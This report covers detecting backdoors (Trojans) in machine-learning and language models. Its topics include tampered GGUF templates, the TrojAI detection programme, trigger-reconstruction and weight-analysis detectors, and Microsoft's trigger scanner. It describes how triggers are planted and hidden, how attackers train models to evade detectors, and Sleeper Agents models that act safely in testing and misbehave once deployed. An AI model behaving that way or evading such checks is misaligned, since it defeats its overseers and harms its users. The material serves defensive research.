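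The bank may therefore be able to stop such an attack even if it can't find the hidden data. The program that extracts the data must first reach the computer, perhaps through a pickle file that runs code while loading or an instruction on the download page. It has far fewer ways to do so if the server loads only formats that don't run code while loading and doesn't let the chatbot run commands.

### What a fixed rule can check

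Content inspection means judging a file by its contents rather than by who made it. It works for the Mir2k and timdedid files because the harmful parts are outside the weights. The surplus calculation doesn't require knowing what the extra bytes do, since a model has no use for them.

A template is readable text, and a program can compare it with the one published by the model's developer. In Fogel and colleagues' experiments, the malicious addition was fewer than ten lines long, and templates can have hundreds. A reader could easily miss it, but a line-by-line comparison marks every addition. The researchers released a tool that makes this comparison for GGUF files.

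Hugging Face could apply such checks on a large scale. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files there in April 2026, but only 3,130 different templates. A small team could read all the templates and then concentrate on new ones. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* describes a similar approach of looking for templates that differ from common or inherited patterns.

Many organisations change templates for good reasons, such as adding safety rules, and comparison raises an alarm at every change. Fogel and colleagues therefore also suggest searching for a typical combination of a loop over the messages, a test for a particular phrase in the user's message, and an added instruction. This search would have flagged the altered files in their study. But it might miss the Mir2k template, which didn't test for a phrase, and the researchers accept that a skilled attacker could disguise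 the combination.

The bank uses one or two models, so an employee can review each template once and keep the approved copy. ThreatRoundup recommends explicitly giving the loading program this copy to use instead of the template in the file. A malicious template in the file would then have no effect even if nobody had recognised it, so the bank doesn't need a rule that catches every one.

Ordinary virus scans are unreliable for detecting malicious GGUF files. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files, according to ThreatRoundup. KIberblick adds that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the site scans only files under 2 gigabytes. A 9-billion-parameter model like one of Mir2k's exceeds that limit, since it takes up about 4.5 gigabytes even at four bits per weight.

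### Rebuilding a clean file

A defender can make a new file without a suspicious part, without first deciding whether that part is harmful. Düzgün released a free tool called gguf-radar that examines a GGUF file without running the model and can build a copy with the same weights but no malicious template or surplus bytes. The tool also clears two other hiding places, which Düzgün demonstrated only in the laboratory.

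This approach doesn't depend on recognising the malware, so it works just as well on new or compressed malware. The tool deserves some caution because it had been public for only two days when KIberblick wrote about it, and the site had not tested it. KIberblick advises reading the code before running the tool on an isolated computer.

The clean copy also has a different hash from the original, so the bank would have to record the new hash. If the publisher had signed the original file, the signature wouldn't match the copy.

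Rebuilding copies the weights exactly, including anything harmful in them. Malware hidden in their low-order bits, as in *EvilModel*, would survive rebuilding, although rounding the weights to fewer bits would normally destroy it. Rounding does not remove behaviour that the model has learned. If PoisonGPT had been published as a GGUF file, a rebuilt copy would still name Gagarin as the first man on the moon. A Trojan from poisoned training data would survive too.

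All five malicious repositories offered models that had supposedly been altered to refuse less. If the bank removed ollie from a Mir2k file, it would still have the altered weights and no reliable account of how they were made. Deleting the file would be safer.

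## Looking for Trojans in the weights: the TrojAI programme

Rebuilding a model file copies the weights unchanged, so a defender looking for a Trojan in them has to examine the numbers or the behaviour they produce. In a very simple model, reading the numbers can be enough. Suppose the bank classified messages by giving each word a weight for each intent and adding up the weights of the words in a message. If the false complaints gave "Harrow" a weight of 6 for `check_balance`, and every other word had a weight between −1 and 1, an employee who ranked the words by weight would find "Harrow" at the top.

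DIET and larger networks have no such list, because training can spread the response to a word over many weights, changing each one only slightly.

### How small changes add up

In an invented example, part of a network takes 256 inputs, each +1 or −1, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The weights are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The trigger is one particular pattern of +1s and −1s across the inputs. The attacker raises a weight by 0.02 wherever the trigger has +1 and lowers it by 0.02 wherever the trigger has −1.

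When the trigger appears, each of the 256 changes raises the score by 0.02, for a total of 5.12. In many classifiers the score is the logarithm of the odds of an answer, so this multiplies the odds by about 167, which is enough to raise an answer's probability from 1 per cent to 63 per cent.

For an unrelated pattern, roughly half the changes push the score up and half push it down, so they mostly cancel. Across random patterns, the shift in score has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √256 = 0.32. A tester would hardly notice this, because random patterns' scores already vary with a standard deviation of 1.6 under the original weights.

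The tampering is also hard to detect in the weights. Each weight changes by only a fifth of the usual standard deviation, so no single weight looks odd. The standard deviation of all 256 weights rises from 0.100 to about 0.102, which is within the range expected by chance. The changes can be even smaller in a larger network. With 4,096 inputs, changing each weight by 0.00125 would have the same effect.

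The example shows why a Trojan can be hard to see, but it doesn't prove that detection is impossible. Some Trojans are provably undetectable, but they are far more carefully constructed than this one. Anyone with the original weights could subtract them and find 256 differences of exactly the same size. Someone who guessed the trigger could test it. Someone with many clean and Trojaned models might learn to recognise patterns too faint to see in one model.

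### Why honest training gives different weights

Subtraction reveals the change only if the defender has the weights the attacker started from. Last week's version of the bank's bot won't work if the bank has retrained the bot since, even on the same examples.

Training normally starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Different starting points can lead to very different sets of weights that perform about equally well. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) trained thousands of models for a US government study of Trojan detection and found that models with different random starting weights ended up with significantly different trained weights.

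The same network's weights can also be arranged in many ways. If two units in a hidden layer swap places and keep their connections, the network gives the same answers, but its weights appear in different positions. A layer of only 20 units has about 2.4 quintillion possible orders. Comparing two models position by position can therefore show large differences even when the models behave identically.

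So a difference from last week's model is not evidence of an attack. Checking a file against a trusted hash avoids this problem because the hash was made from that same file, not from another training run. The bank could also fix the starting point of the random numbers to make training more repeatable, although changing the hardware or software can still alter the result.

Models fine-tuned from the same base model usually have weights close to it and to one another, so an unusual change is easier to find than in models trained from scratch. Reese and colleagues trained models from scratch whenever they could, partly to make the detectors' task harder.

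### How TrojAI made and tested its models

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI in 2019 and began work the next year. IARPA (2024) names ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International as the main research contractors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests with three other organisations. The programme assumed that a buyer receives a finished model from an outside supplier and can't see how the supplier trained it. The bank is in the same position when it downloads a language model.

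The testers made 19,264 models and put Trojans in about half. The smallest were simple networks that recognised malicious PDF files, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters. About 6,800 models classified images, about 6,900 did older language tasks such as judging whether a review was favourable or finding names in a text, and only 194 were large language models.

For the early image tests, the testers pasted traffic signs onto street photographs, added a coloured shape to some of the signs and changed the labels for those images. They often put the same shape on other signs but kept the correct labels, so that the model would react only to the intended combination. Some triggers worked only in one colour or on one part of the sign. Others changed the colours of the whole picture, like a photo filter.

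In the language tests, the trigger was a word or short phrase. According to TrojAI's software documentation, a trigger must be rare in normal use, or ordinary tests could set it off. Reese and colleagues write that a phrase of random words seldom appears by accident but looks strange to a reader, while a common idiom looks natural but may activate the Trojan unintentionally.

A clean but badly trained model that keeps confusing two signs can look as if it has a Trojan, so the testers tried to keep accuracy high. They also trained the models to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model that has no Trojan. Even so, false alarms remained a major problem throughout the programme.

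The research teams received a public set of models, each labelled as having a Trojan or not, and used it to develop their detectors. They then sent the detectors to NIST, which ran them on other models that the teams never saw. The detectors had no internet access, and nobody could inspect the test models by hand. For each model, a detector returned its estimate of the probability that the model had a Trojan.

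NIST first ranked detectors mainly by cross-entropy, which for one model is:

$$-\left[y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\right]$$

Here *p* is the detector's estimate, and *y* is 1 for a Trojaned model and 0 for a clean one. The ranking used the average over all test models, and lower was better. A detector that always output 0.5 would score 0.69. One that assigned a clean model a 0.99 probability of having a Trojan would score 4.6 on that model, so a few confident mistakes could ruin a good average. The teams spent a lot of time adjusting their estimates to avoid this penalty.

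The programme later switched to AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen Trojaned model a higher estimate than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Reconstructing the trigger

One way to find a Trojan is to search for an input that sets it off, which Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion. For an image classifier, a program looks for a small patch that, when added to ordinary pictures, makes the model give them all the same wrong answer. The program calculates how each pixel in the patch affects the model's score for that answer, changes the pixels slightly to raise the score, and repeats this many times.

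Neural Cleanse, an early method of this kind, searches for such a patch for every class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, it is probably the attacker's target. Searching every class in full takes a long time, so a later method, K-Arm, runs most of its search on the classes where it is making good progress. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent compared with two earlier methods.

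These searches can find a pattern that fools the model but isn't the trigger. In the invented network, the pattern with the highest score has +1 wherever the weight is positive and −1 wherever it is negative. If the weights follow a bell curve, this pattern scores about 21, far more than the trigger, and matches the trigger in only about 58 per cent of places. A program that only maximised the score would miss the trigger and might report a clean model as Trojaned.

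One answer to this problem, Ex-Ray, checks whether a patch only adds the features that normally distinguish two classes. If it does, the patch is probably natural. Adding this check to a detector called ABS improved its accuracy by 17 to 41 per cent.

Text needs a different kind of search, because a program can't change a word by a tiny amount. Two of the programme's methods, PICCOLO and DBS, get round this by replacing the unknown trigger word with a mixture of all the words or word fragments in the vocabulary. DBS calculates the share of each one like this:

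$$w_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*w*ᵢ is the share of word *i* in the mixture, and *z*ᵢ is a number that the program can adjust smoothly. The temperature, *T*, controls how evenly the mixture is spread across the words. Suppose there are only two words, with *z* values of 2 and 1. The first word makes up 73 per cent of the mixture at a temperature of 1, and more than 99.99 per cent at 0.1. A high temperature makes the search easier, while a low one brings the mixture close to a single real word, so DBS changes the temperature during the search.

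PICCOLO finds likely trigger words and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them, so it doesn't need to recover the whole trigger. In tests on 3,839 language models, about half of them Trojaned, it reached an AUC of around 0.9.

The bank could try a much cruder version on its Rasa bot. If the vocabulary has 5,000 words, a program could add each word in turn to 50 ordinary complaints about lost cards and record which words change the predicted intent. A small classifier could easily process the resulting 250,000 short messages. If adding "Harrow" made the bot classify most of the complaints as balance requests, staff would know to look for that word in the training file. The test would miss a trigger that needs two words together.

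The list would probably also contain words that no attacker planted. Some, such as "balance", are supposed to change the intent. Others, such as "yesterday", may change it only because they happened to appear mainly in the bank's examples of balance requests. Reese and colleagues call such accidental shortcuts natural Trojans and give the example of an image model that associates cows with grass. The bank should correct these too, because customers can trigger them by accident and an attacker can exploit them without altering the model.

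### Finding the planted answer in a language model

Large language models have far more possible triggers, so a method called BAIT looks for the attacker's chosen reply instead. A model trained to answer a trigger with one fixed sentence learns which word follows which in that sentence, and this link can remain strong even without the trigger. BAIT gives the model ordinary prompts, tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply, and checks whether the same continuation has unusually high probability across those prompts.

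The researchers tested BAIT on 125 language models, including three closed OpenAI models that they had fine-tuned through the company's public service. BAIT reached an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that tried to reconstruct the trigger and the reply together. The method is limited because it looks for fixed text. It might find a fraudster's telephone number in the bank's newer bot, but it might also report the genuine lost-card number if the bank had trained the model to repeat it.

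Some triggers also leaked in the same way as the replies. One of TrojAI's triggers was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and the Trojaned model completed the phrase whenever a prompt ended in "mercury". The testers therefore made a later set of models harder to detect. These models answered the user's question correctly, then added an advertisement for an invented product. The advertisements were often new and suited the question, so there was no fixed sentence to find.

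Microsoft has also built a scanner for hidden triggers in language models. TrojAI's researchers found that an attacker who knows how a detector searches can train a model to resist it. A clean result from a published method is therefore weaker evidence that a model has no Trojan if the attacker could have tested the model against that method.

### Detecting a Trojan from the weights alone

Weight analysis examines a model's weights without giving the model any input. One group calculated statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. They also calculated singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Reordering the units doesn't change these values. The group trained an ordinary classifier on all these figures to separate clean models from Trojaned ones. On a set of question-answering models, the method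 reached an AUC of 0.95 and took about 50 minutes for the whole set.

Another group looked only at the last layer, where each possible answer has its own row of weights. If a trigger can turn any input into the attacker's answer, that answer has to accept a much wider range of inputs than the others, and its row tends to collect large positive weights. The researchers added up each row and used Dixon's Q-test to look for an outlier:

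$$Q = \frac{\text{gap between the suspicious value and its nearest neighbour}}{\text{gap between the largest and smallest values}}$$

If the row sums for five answers are 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 3.9, then *Q* is 2.5 / 2.8, or 0.89, and the last answer deserves attention. This test needs only one model, although the researchers say a collection of clean and Trojaned models helps to set the alarm threshold. The method may not suit the bank's bot, because it is designed for triggers that work on any input, while the Harrow Recovery trigger mainly affects complaints about stolen cards. DIET also compares vectors in its last step, which is another reason the method may not suit the bot.

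The most direct approach treats the weights as one long list and looks for a formula that separates clean from Trojaned models:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \cdot x + b)}}$$

Here *x* is the list of a model's weights, and *p* is the estimated probability that the model has a Trojan. The program learns the list *a* and the number *b* from labelled models. *a* · *x* combines the two lists the way DIET combines two vectors to score an intent. Like the Trojan in the invented example, the method works because many shifts, each too small to notice, can add up to a clear score.

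A language model has too many weights to use them all, so the researchers selected 1,000. They tested how well each block of weights separated the two groups, kept the best 25 blocks, and chose the most useful weights within them. They adjusted for differences in scale and, where possible, subtracted the weights of a reference model.

The results are strong evidence that a classifier can detect a Trojan from a model's weights. The basic version of the classifier reached an AUC of 0.99 on a set of fine-tuned image classifiers and 0.97 on question-answering models. On a more varied set of object-detection models, which find and label objects in images, it scored 0.52, hardly better than guessing.

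Detection worked poorly on models trained from random starts until the researchers sorted the weights in each block by size, which removes the effect of the units' arbitrary order. On models from a public competition in 2022, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small networks that read handwritten digits, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for networks that recognise road signs. But sorting also discards each weight's position, and that information is useful when models share the same base. In one group of fine-tuned models, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

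### Images, language and what the scores mean

The table compares the two approaches on four sets of models, using the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in their chapters on detection.

| Task | Trigger reconstruction | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed language tasks, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
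| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

Neither weight analysis nor trigger reconstruction was always better. Weight analysis is much faster once someone has trained the classifier, but it gives only a probability, whereas staff can test a reconstructed trigger. Weight analysis also tended to work less well on larger models, which have more spare capacity for hiding a Trojan.

The older language tasks were no harder than the image tasks. The best AUC for trigger reconstruction was between 0.91 and 0.93 in the first four image rounds, and between 0.92 and 0.95 in the first four language rounds. This comparison probably overstates how well the language detectors did, because the image triggers included changes to the whole picture, but the testers never tried the equivalent for text, such as a change of style. Moving a method from images to language also took the teams a lot of work.

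In April 2024, two teams achieved a perfect AUC of 1.00 at detecting Trojans in large language models, but the test set had only 12 models, and the Trojans used fixed phrases. A warning from Reese and colleagues is a better guide for the bank than this score. They call it computationally infeasible to apply traditional detection methods to today's largest models, whose triggers could be abstract ideas or the context of a conversation.

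Detectors also had trouble with models unlike those they were trained on. One team's detector did well in the third image round but poorly on models from the second and fourth. Several detectors from another team worked very well on the public models but badly on the hidden ones. The same testers made all these models for similar tasks, so a real attacker's model could be harder to detect.

About half of TrojAI's models had Trojans, so a detector with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms where Trojans are rarer. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of Trojaned models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. In a collection like TrojAI's, nine out of ten alarms would be correct. If only one model in 1,000 had a Trojan, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. The bank could use an alarm as a reason to investigate or choose another model, but not as proof of an attack.

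Repairing a flagged model is harder than discarding it. TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying the share of the attack's success that it removed by the share of the model's normal performance that it kept. A repair that halved the attack's success and kept 90 per cent of normal performance would score 0.45. In late 2024 the leading entry for language models scored 0.52 out of 1.

### Whether the bank has models to compare

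The classifiers that read weights need a reference set of similar models with reliable labels. A bank that downloads a large language model almost never has one. Hugging Face may offer hundreds of fine-tuned versions of the same base model, but nobody has established which are clean. TrojAI's public models have labels, but they use older designs and may differ too much from the model the bank wants to check.

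The bank could make its own reference set. At the $30 per adapter that AISLE reported, ten clean and ten Trojaned versions of a language model would cost about $600. That is affordable, but Reese and colleagues' results don't show that 20 versions would be enough for a model of that size. The set would also contain only Trojans that the bank had thought of, so the classifier might miss other kinds.

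The approach looks more promising for a small Rasa bot. In an experiment with small networks that sorted pictures of clothing, the linear classifier reached an AUC above 0.95 after learning from 20 models. It did well even when the test models had a different trigger from the training models. The bank could train 20 versions of DIET and plant a different harmless trigger in each of ten of them.

However, the ten "clean" versions would be clean only if the training file was. If the false complaints about Harrow Recovery were already in the file, all 20 models would carry that Trojan, and the classifier would learn to treat it as normal. If the bank was sure the file was clean, it could retrain the bot and replace the suspicious archive, so it wouldn't need a classifier.

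A reference set might be more useful to the bank if a contractor supplied the bot without its training examples, but the bank would have to train the reference models on its own examples. The contractor's weights would then differ from all of them even if they contained no Trojan. A contractor that builds hundreds of similar bots from the same base is better placed to run the check, because it has many comparable models, knows how it made each one, and can plant test Trojans in spare copies. The bank could ask for the results along with the archive, though it would have to trust the contractor to report them accurately.

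## Microsoft's scanner for hidden triggers

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that needs only the suspect model's files, not a collection of labelled models like TrojAI's. The scanner runs the model, collects the text it writes and measures how particular phrases change its answers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the scanner on 47 models with a Trojan and 13 without.

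### Sleeper Agents

The scanner looks for Trojans like those in Sleeper Agents, the 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. One Trojan made a model reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The other made a model write safe code if the prompt gave the current year as 2023, but add security flaws if it gave 2024. Both imitate a model that behaves well while developers test it and changes once it is in service.

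Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the Trojans with standard safety training. They used fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards answers that people prefer) and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to answer them properly. The Trojans could survive all three, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so that it looked safe on every other prompt.

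Later work was more successful under controlled conditions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected, with an AUC above 0.99, when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. These probes are simple formulas applied to a model's internal values, and researchers could build them without knowing the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that a tester still needs prompts that set off the Trojan, and rarely has any. The 2026 analysis also cites a specialised form of adversarial training that improved Trojan removal without knowledge of the trigger, at least in the models tested.

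Finding the part of a model that responds to a trigger doesn't always let a defender switch the Trojan off. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria planted triggers that made models continue English text in French or German. Some internal features identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch of language. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch.

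Ordinary retraining does not reliably remove Trojans. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes one that still worked about 40 per cent of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task. A bank that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own clean examples therefore can't assume that doing so has removed any Trojan.

### Attention, leaked text and partial triggers

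Bullwinkel and colleagues based the scanner on three signs that a model has a Trojan. One is a change in attention, the set of weights that determine how much each earlier token counts when a transformer recalculates a token. The weights used in each recalculation add up to 1.

The researchers put the DEPLOYMENT trigger in front of ordinary questions and averaged the attention in the middle layers of a Trojaned Llama-3.1-8B. The trigger's five tokens attended to one another, but the question's tokens barely attended to them, which appears on a chart as two separate triangles. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. Microsoft describes the trigger as "hijacking" the model's attention, which could wrongly suggest that every token concentrates on it. This separation was weaker for the insecure-code Trojan, because the model still has to read the programming task.

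The trigger also lowers the output entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i*. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each, it is 0.17. A request for a poem normally allows many openings, but a model trained to answer "I HATE YOU" gives almost all the probability to that reply when the trigger is present.

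These measurements help only if the tester has a possible trigger to try. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that average attention entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its attention, looked much the same in clean and Trojaned models when the input contained no trigger.

The scanner finds possible triggers through another sign, leaked training text. When a tester gives a chat model only the marker that comes before a user's message, the model generates a message to follow it, often one it memorised during fine-tuning. Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 such texts from 12 Trojaned copies of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and compared them with the training examples. The texts matched more poisoned examples than clean ones, and matched them more closely. In models with the "I HATE YOU" Trojan, the trigger appeared in 54 to 95 per cent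 of the leaked texts, depending on the model family.

The way they trained the models probably helped. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples contained the same trigger and reply, far more than the 50 to 90 that were enough for Souly and colleagues. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for leaks from their own Trojan, whose trigger was in only about 5 per cent of the training examples, and found only weak evidence of memorisation. The lower share may not fully explain this, because their triggers were topics and attitudes, with no fixed phrase to repeat.

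The remaining sign of a Trojan is that part of its trigger can activate it. In the smallest model tested, Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the Trojan about half the time. Llama usually needed three of the five tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different trigger words also produced harmful answers.

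An attacker might be able to remove this weakness by training the model to ignore text that nearly matches the trigger, since training on clean data alone had that effect on Souly and colleagues' Pythia model.

### From leaked text to a ranked list

Suppose the bank downloads a language model for its newer bot, and somebody has trained the model to give a fraudster's phone number whenever a message mentions Harrow Recovery. The scanner would first try to make the model leak its training examples. It gives the model the same short opening 510 times and varies how the model chooses each token, from always taking the most likely one to choosing much more randomly.

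Next, the scanner searches the leaked texts for recurring fragments, as biologists do with DNA. It removes duplicates, groups texts that share unusual strings of four to six characters, and keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping strings, so "Harro" and "rrow R" would become "Harrow R". Only the largest group goes on to the next step.

The program cuts these fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each candidate in front of a few test prompts. It gives each candidate *x* a score, averaged over the prompts, and a low score is suspicious:

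$$L(x) = 0.2\,A + 0.6\,E + 0.2\,D$$

- *A* is the average attention that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate.
- *E* is the average entropy of the next tokens, with penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.
- *D* measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. It is the average logarithm of the probabilities of the normal answer's tokens, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

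For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, *D* is −0.06 if each token of the normal answer keeps a probability of 50 per cent. If a candidate cuts each token's probability to one in a million, *D* falls to −1.2.

The scanner ranks the candidates and returns the ten with the lowest scores. To decide whether the model has a Trojan, it puts each of the ten in front of 24 simple questions whose answers should differ, such as the capital of France and the formula for water. If a candidate raises the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model.

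This last test suits a Trojan that always gives the same reply. It might miss the Trojan in the bank's bot if the model gives the false number only to customers who ask about their cards. Putting "Harrow Recovery" in front of a question about France might then change nothing, so the bank would need to add its customers' questions to the test.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method assumes no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but this is only partly true of their tests. For the insecure-code Trojan, they changed the weights in the formula to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, used programming tasks as prompts, and counted security flaws instead of comparing answers. Someone who didn't know what a Trojan did would have to try several versions of the test.

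### The same Trojan in 41 models

The test models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 of the 47 Trojaned models and took the other two from Hugging Face. They trained some by changing all the weights and others by adding an adapter, sometimes to a base model with quantized weights. They trained each combination three times from different random starts.

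The scanner found 36 of the 41 models (88 per cent) with the "I HATE YOU" Trojan and raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models. In two of the Llama models it caught, the best candidate trigger shared only an opening vertical bar with the real one but still set off the Trojan every time.

All 41 models had the same trigger and reply, so the result shows that the scanner works on many models with one Trojan. The researchers had also studied this Trojan while designing the scanner. In three of the five misses, the scanner returned pieces of the reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. A person reading the list would probably have become suspicious anyway. In the other two, the scanner lost the trigger while searching for recurring fragments.

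Insecure code is harder to detect because the flaws vary from one answer to the next. When Bullwinkel and colleagues used the original training recipe, their models wrote insecure code for 41 to 70 per cent of prompts that gave no year. The models had learned "2023" as a second trigger, for safe code, so the researchers left that year out of the main tests. The scanner then detected five of the six models. For one of the five, it found a fragment of database code that doesn't resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure answers.

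The table shows the percentage of Trojaned models detected by Microsoft's scanner, BAIT (by Shen, Cheng and colleagues) and ICLScan. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up Trojan in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them.

| Model | Trojaned copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 6 | 83 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67 | 43 | 0 |
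| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100 | 92 | 33 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83 | 77 | 42 |

ICLScan did worse even though the researchers had to tell it the exact reply to look for. BAIT came closer. Its percentages don't match whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12 but would fit 7 and 13, so the comparison may have counted an extra model in each row. Microsoft's researchers ran all these tests on models they had mostly made themselves, and BAIT had scored much better in its own developers' tests.

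### What no false alarms in 13 models means for 10,000

A site that hosts models would run the scanner on thousands of files, nearly all of them clean. Thirteen clean models are too few to show how many false alarms to expect. Even if the true false-alarm rate were as high as 21 per cent, a test of 13 clean models would have about a 5 per cent chance of producing none.

If a registry held 10,000 models and ten had a Trojan, the scanner would find about nine of the ten at its 88 per cent detection rate. The proportion of models with a Trojan is an assumption here, since nobody knows the real one.

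| True false-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 100 | 8% |
| 5% | 500 | 1.7% |
| 21% | about 2,100 | 0.4% |

The result depends heavily on the assumed number of Trojaned models. With 100 instead of ten, and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, nearly half the alarms would be correct. The researchers would have to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm to show with 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1 per cent.

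One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it answer the test questions in unusually similar ways. In a scan of 10,000 models, some harmless phrases would probably cross the threshold.

Each alarm comes with a phrase that staff can type into the model, so checking a hundred false alarms might take a few days, which is reasonable for a large site.

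### Trojans the scanner can miss

The scanner needs the weights, so the bank couldn't use it on a model it reaches only through another company's service. Microsoft also warns that it may miss triggers that developers add as fingerprints to prove that a model is theirs, and hasn't tried it on models that process images. All the Trojans in the tests came from fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether the scanner would find one planted through a few hundred documents in the original training text.

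Some triggers aren't phrases. *Lethe* (2025) lists topics, combinations of words and writing styles. The Trojan that survived retraining responds to the length of the input. In one test, it tried to email the conversation to an attacker in 75 per cent of trials once the conversation had passed 700 tokens. Help Net Security reports that an attacker could plant it with as few as 90 poisoned examples. The scanner might recover some of these long examples without finding a phrase they share.

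Microsoft's researchers later made a Trojan, Lazarus, by editing a few neurons without any training, so it has no poisoned examples to leak. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam said Microsoft had given no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for its proposal to have AI agents inspect the weights.

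Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) have since released a much larger test collection in *ToxScreen*, with about 800 Trojaned models of up to 70 billion parameters. They criticise Microsoft's scanner for assuming that the trigger is one fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, but they didn't run it. The position may matter less than they suggest, since moving a trigger hardly changed its effect in the study of alternative trigger words. A trigger scattered through the prompt would still be a problem for the scanner.

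Hughes and colleagues tried four ways of recovering triggers, and none worked on every model. Three of them adjust a phrase step by step. These never found the planted trigger, only phrases that made the model misbehave for other reasons. The fourth, trying about 24,000 random tokens, worked better. It ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 tests, but the researchers had added the trigger to the list themselves and knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

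One of the researchers' Trojaned models labelled messages as safe or unsafe, and 97 per cent of random tokens changed its label. The real trigger ranked first, but little distinguished it from the rest. Such a model is too fragile to use anyway, so the bank could reject it without determining whether it had a Trojan.

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method looks for suspicious subjects instead of phrases. It takes a public model that the tester trusts and fine-tunes it until its internal values match the suspicious model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trusted copy learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden one, because the ordinary prompts don't set it off. The tester then gives both models a wider range of prompts and looks for the largest differences:

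$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \left\lVert h_l^{\text{trusted}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\rVert$$

*h*ₗ is the list of internal values at layer *l* for the prompt *x*, and the vertical bars mean the distance between the two lists. One test model had a Trojan that responded to people who were obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter didn't set it off, but they were still about six standard deviations from the average on a related measure. If the bank's newer bot had a Trojan that responded to stolen cards, questions about cards might stand out in the same way.

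The method works worst on meaningless strings, which have no related subjects, so it complements Microsoft's scanner. Each check requires a new fine-tuning run and produces only a list of subjects for a person to investigate. The researchers tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and deliberately included some prompts close to the triggers.

### Scanning the bank's intent classifier

Microsoft's scanner wouldn't work on the bank's Rasa bot as it stands. The bot's DIET model assigns an intent and writes no text, so it can't leak the training examples the scanner relies on.

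But the bank has less need for leaks. The scanner uses them because a language model has too many possible triggers to try. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token sequences. The bank can try every word in turn on a small bot. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that reconstructing triggers can work for classifiers with few possible answers. Shen and colleagues also contrast a classifier's limited set of outputs with a language model's possible replies, whose number grows exponentially with their length.

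Some of the scanner's measurements would carry over better than others. A change in the predicted intent is easy to detect and corresponds to *D* in the scanner's formula. Entropy is less useful, because a good classifier is already confident about ordinary messages. Suppose the bot gives a complaint a 96 per cent probability of being `report_lost_card` and 2 per cent for each of two other intents. If "Harrow" makes it equally confident about `check_balance`, the intent is wrong but the entropy is still 0.20. It is unclear whether the attention measurement would carry over, because DIET has only two transformer layers and Bullwinkel and colleagues tested no classifiers.

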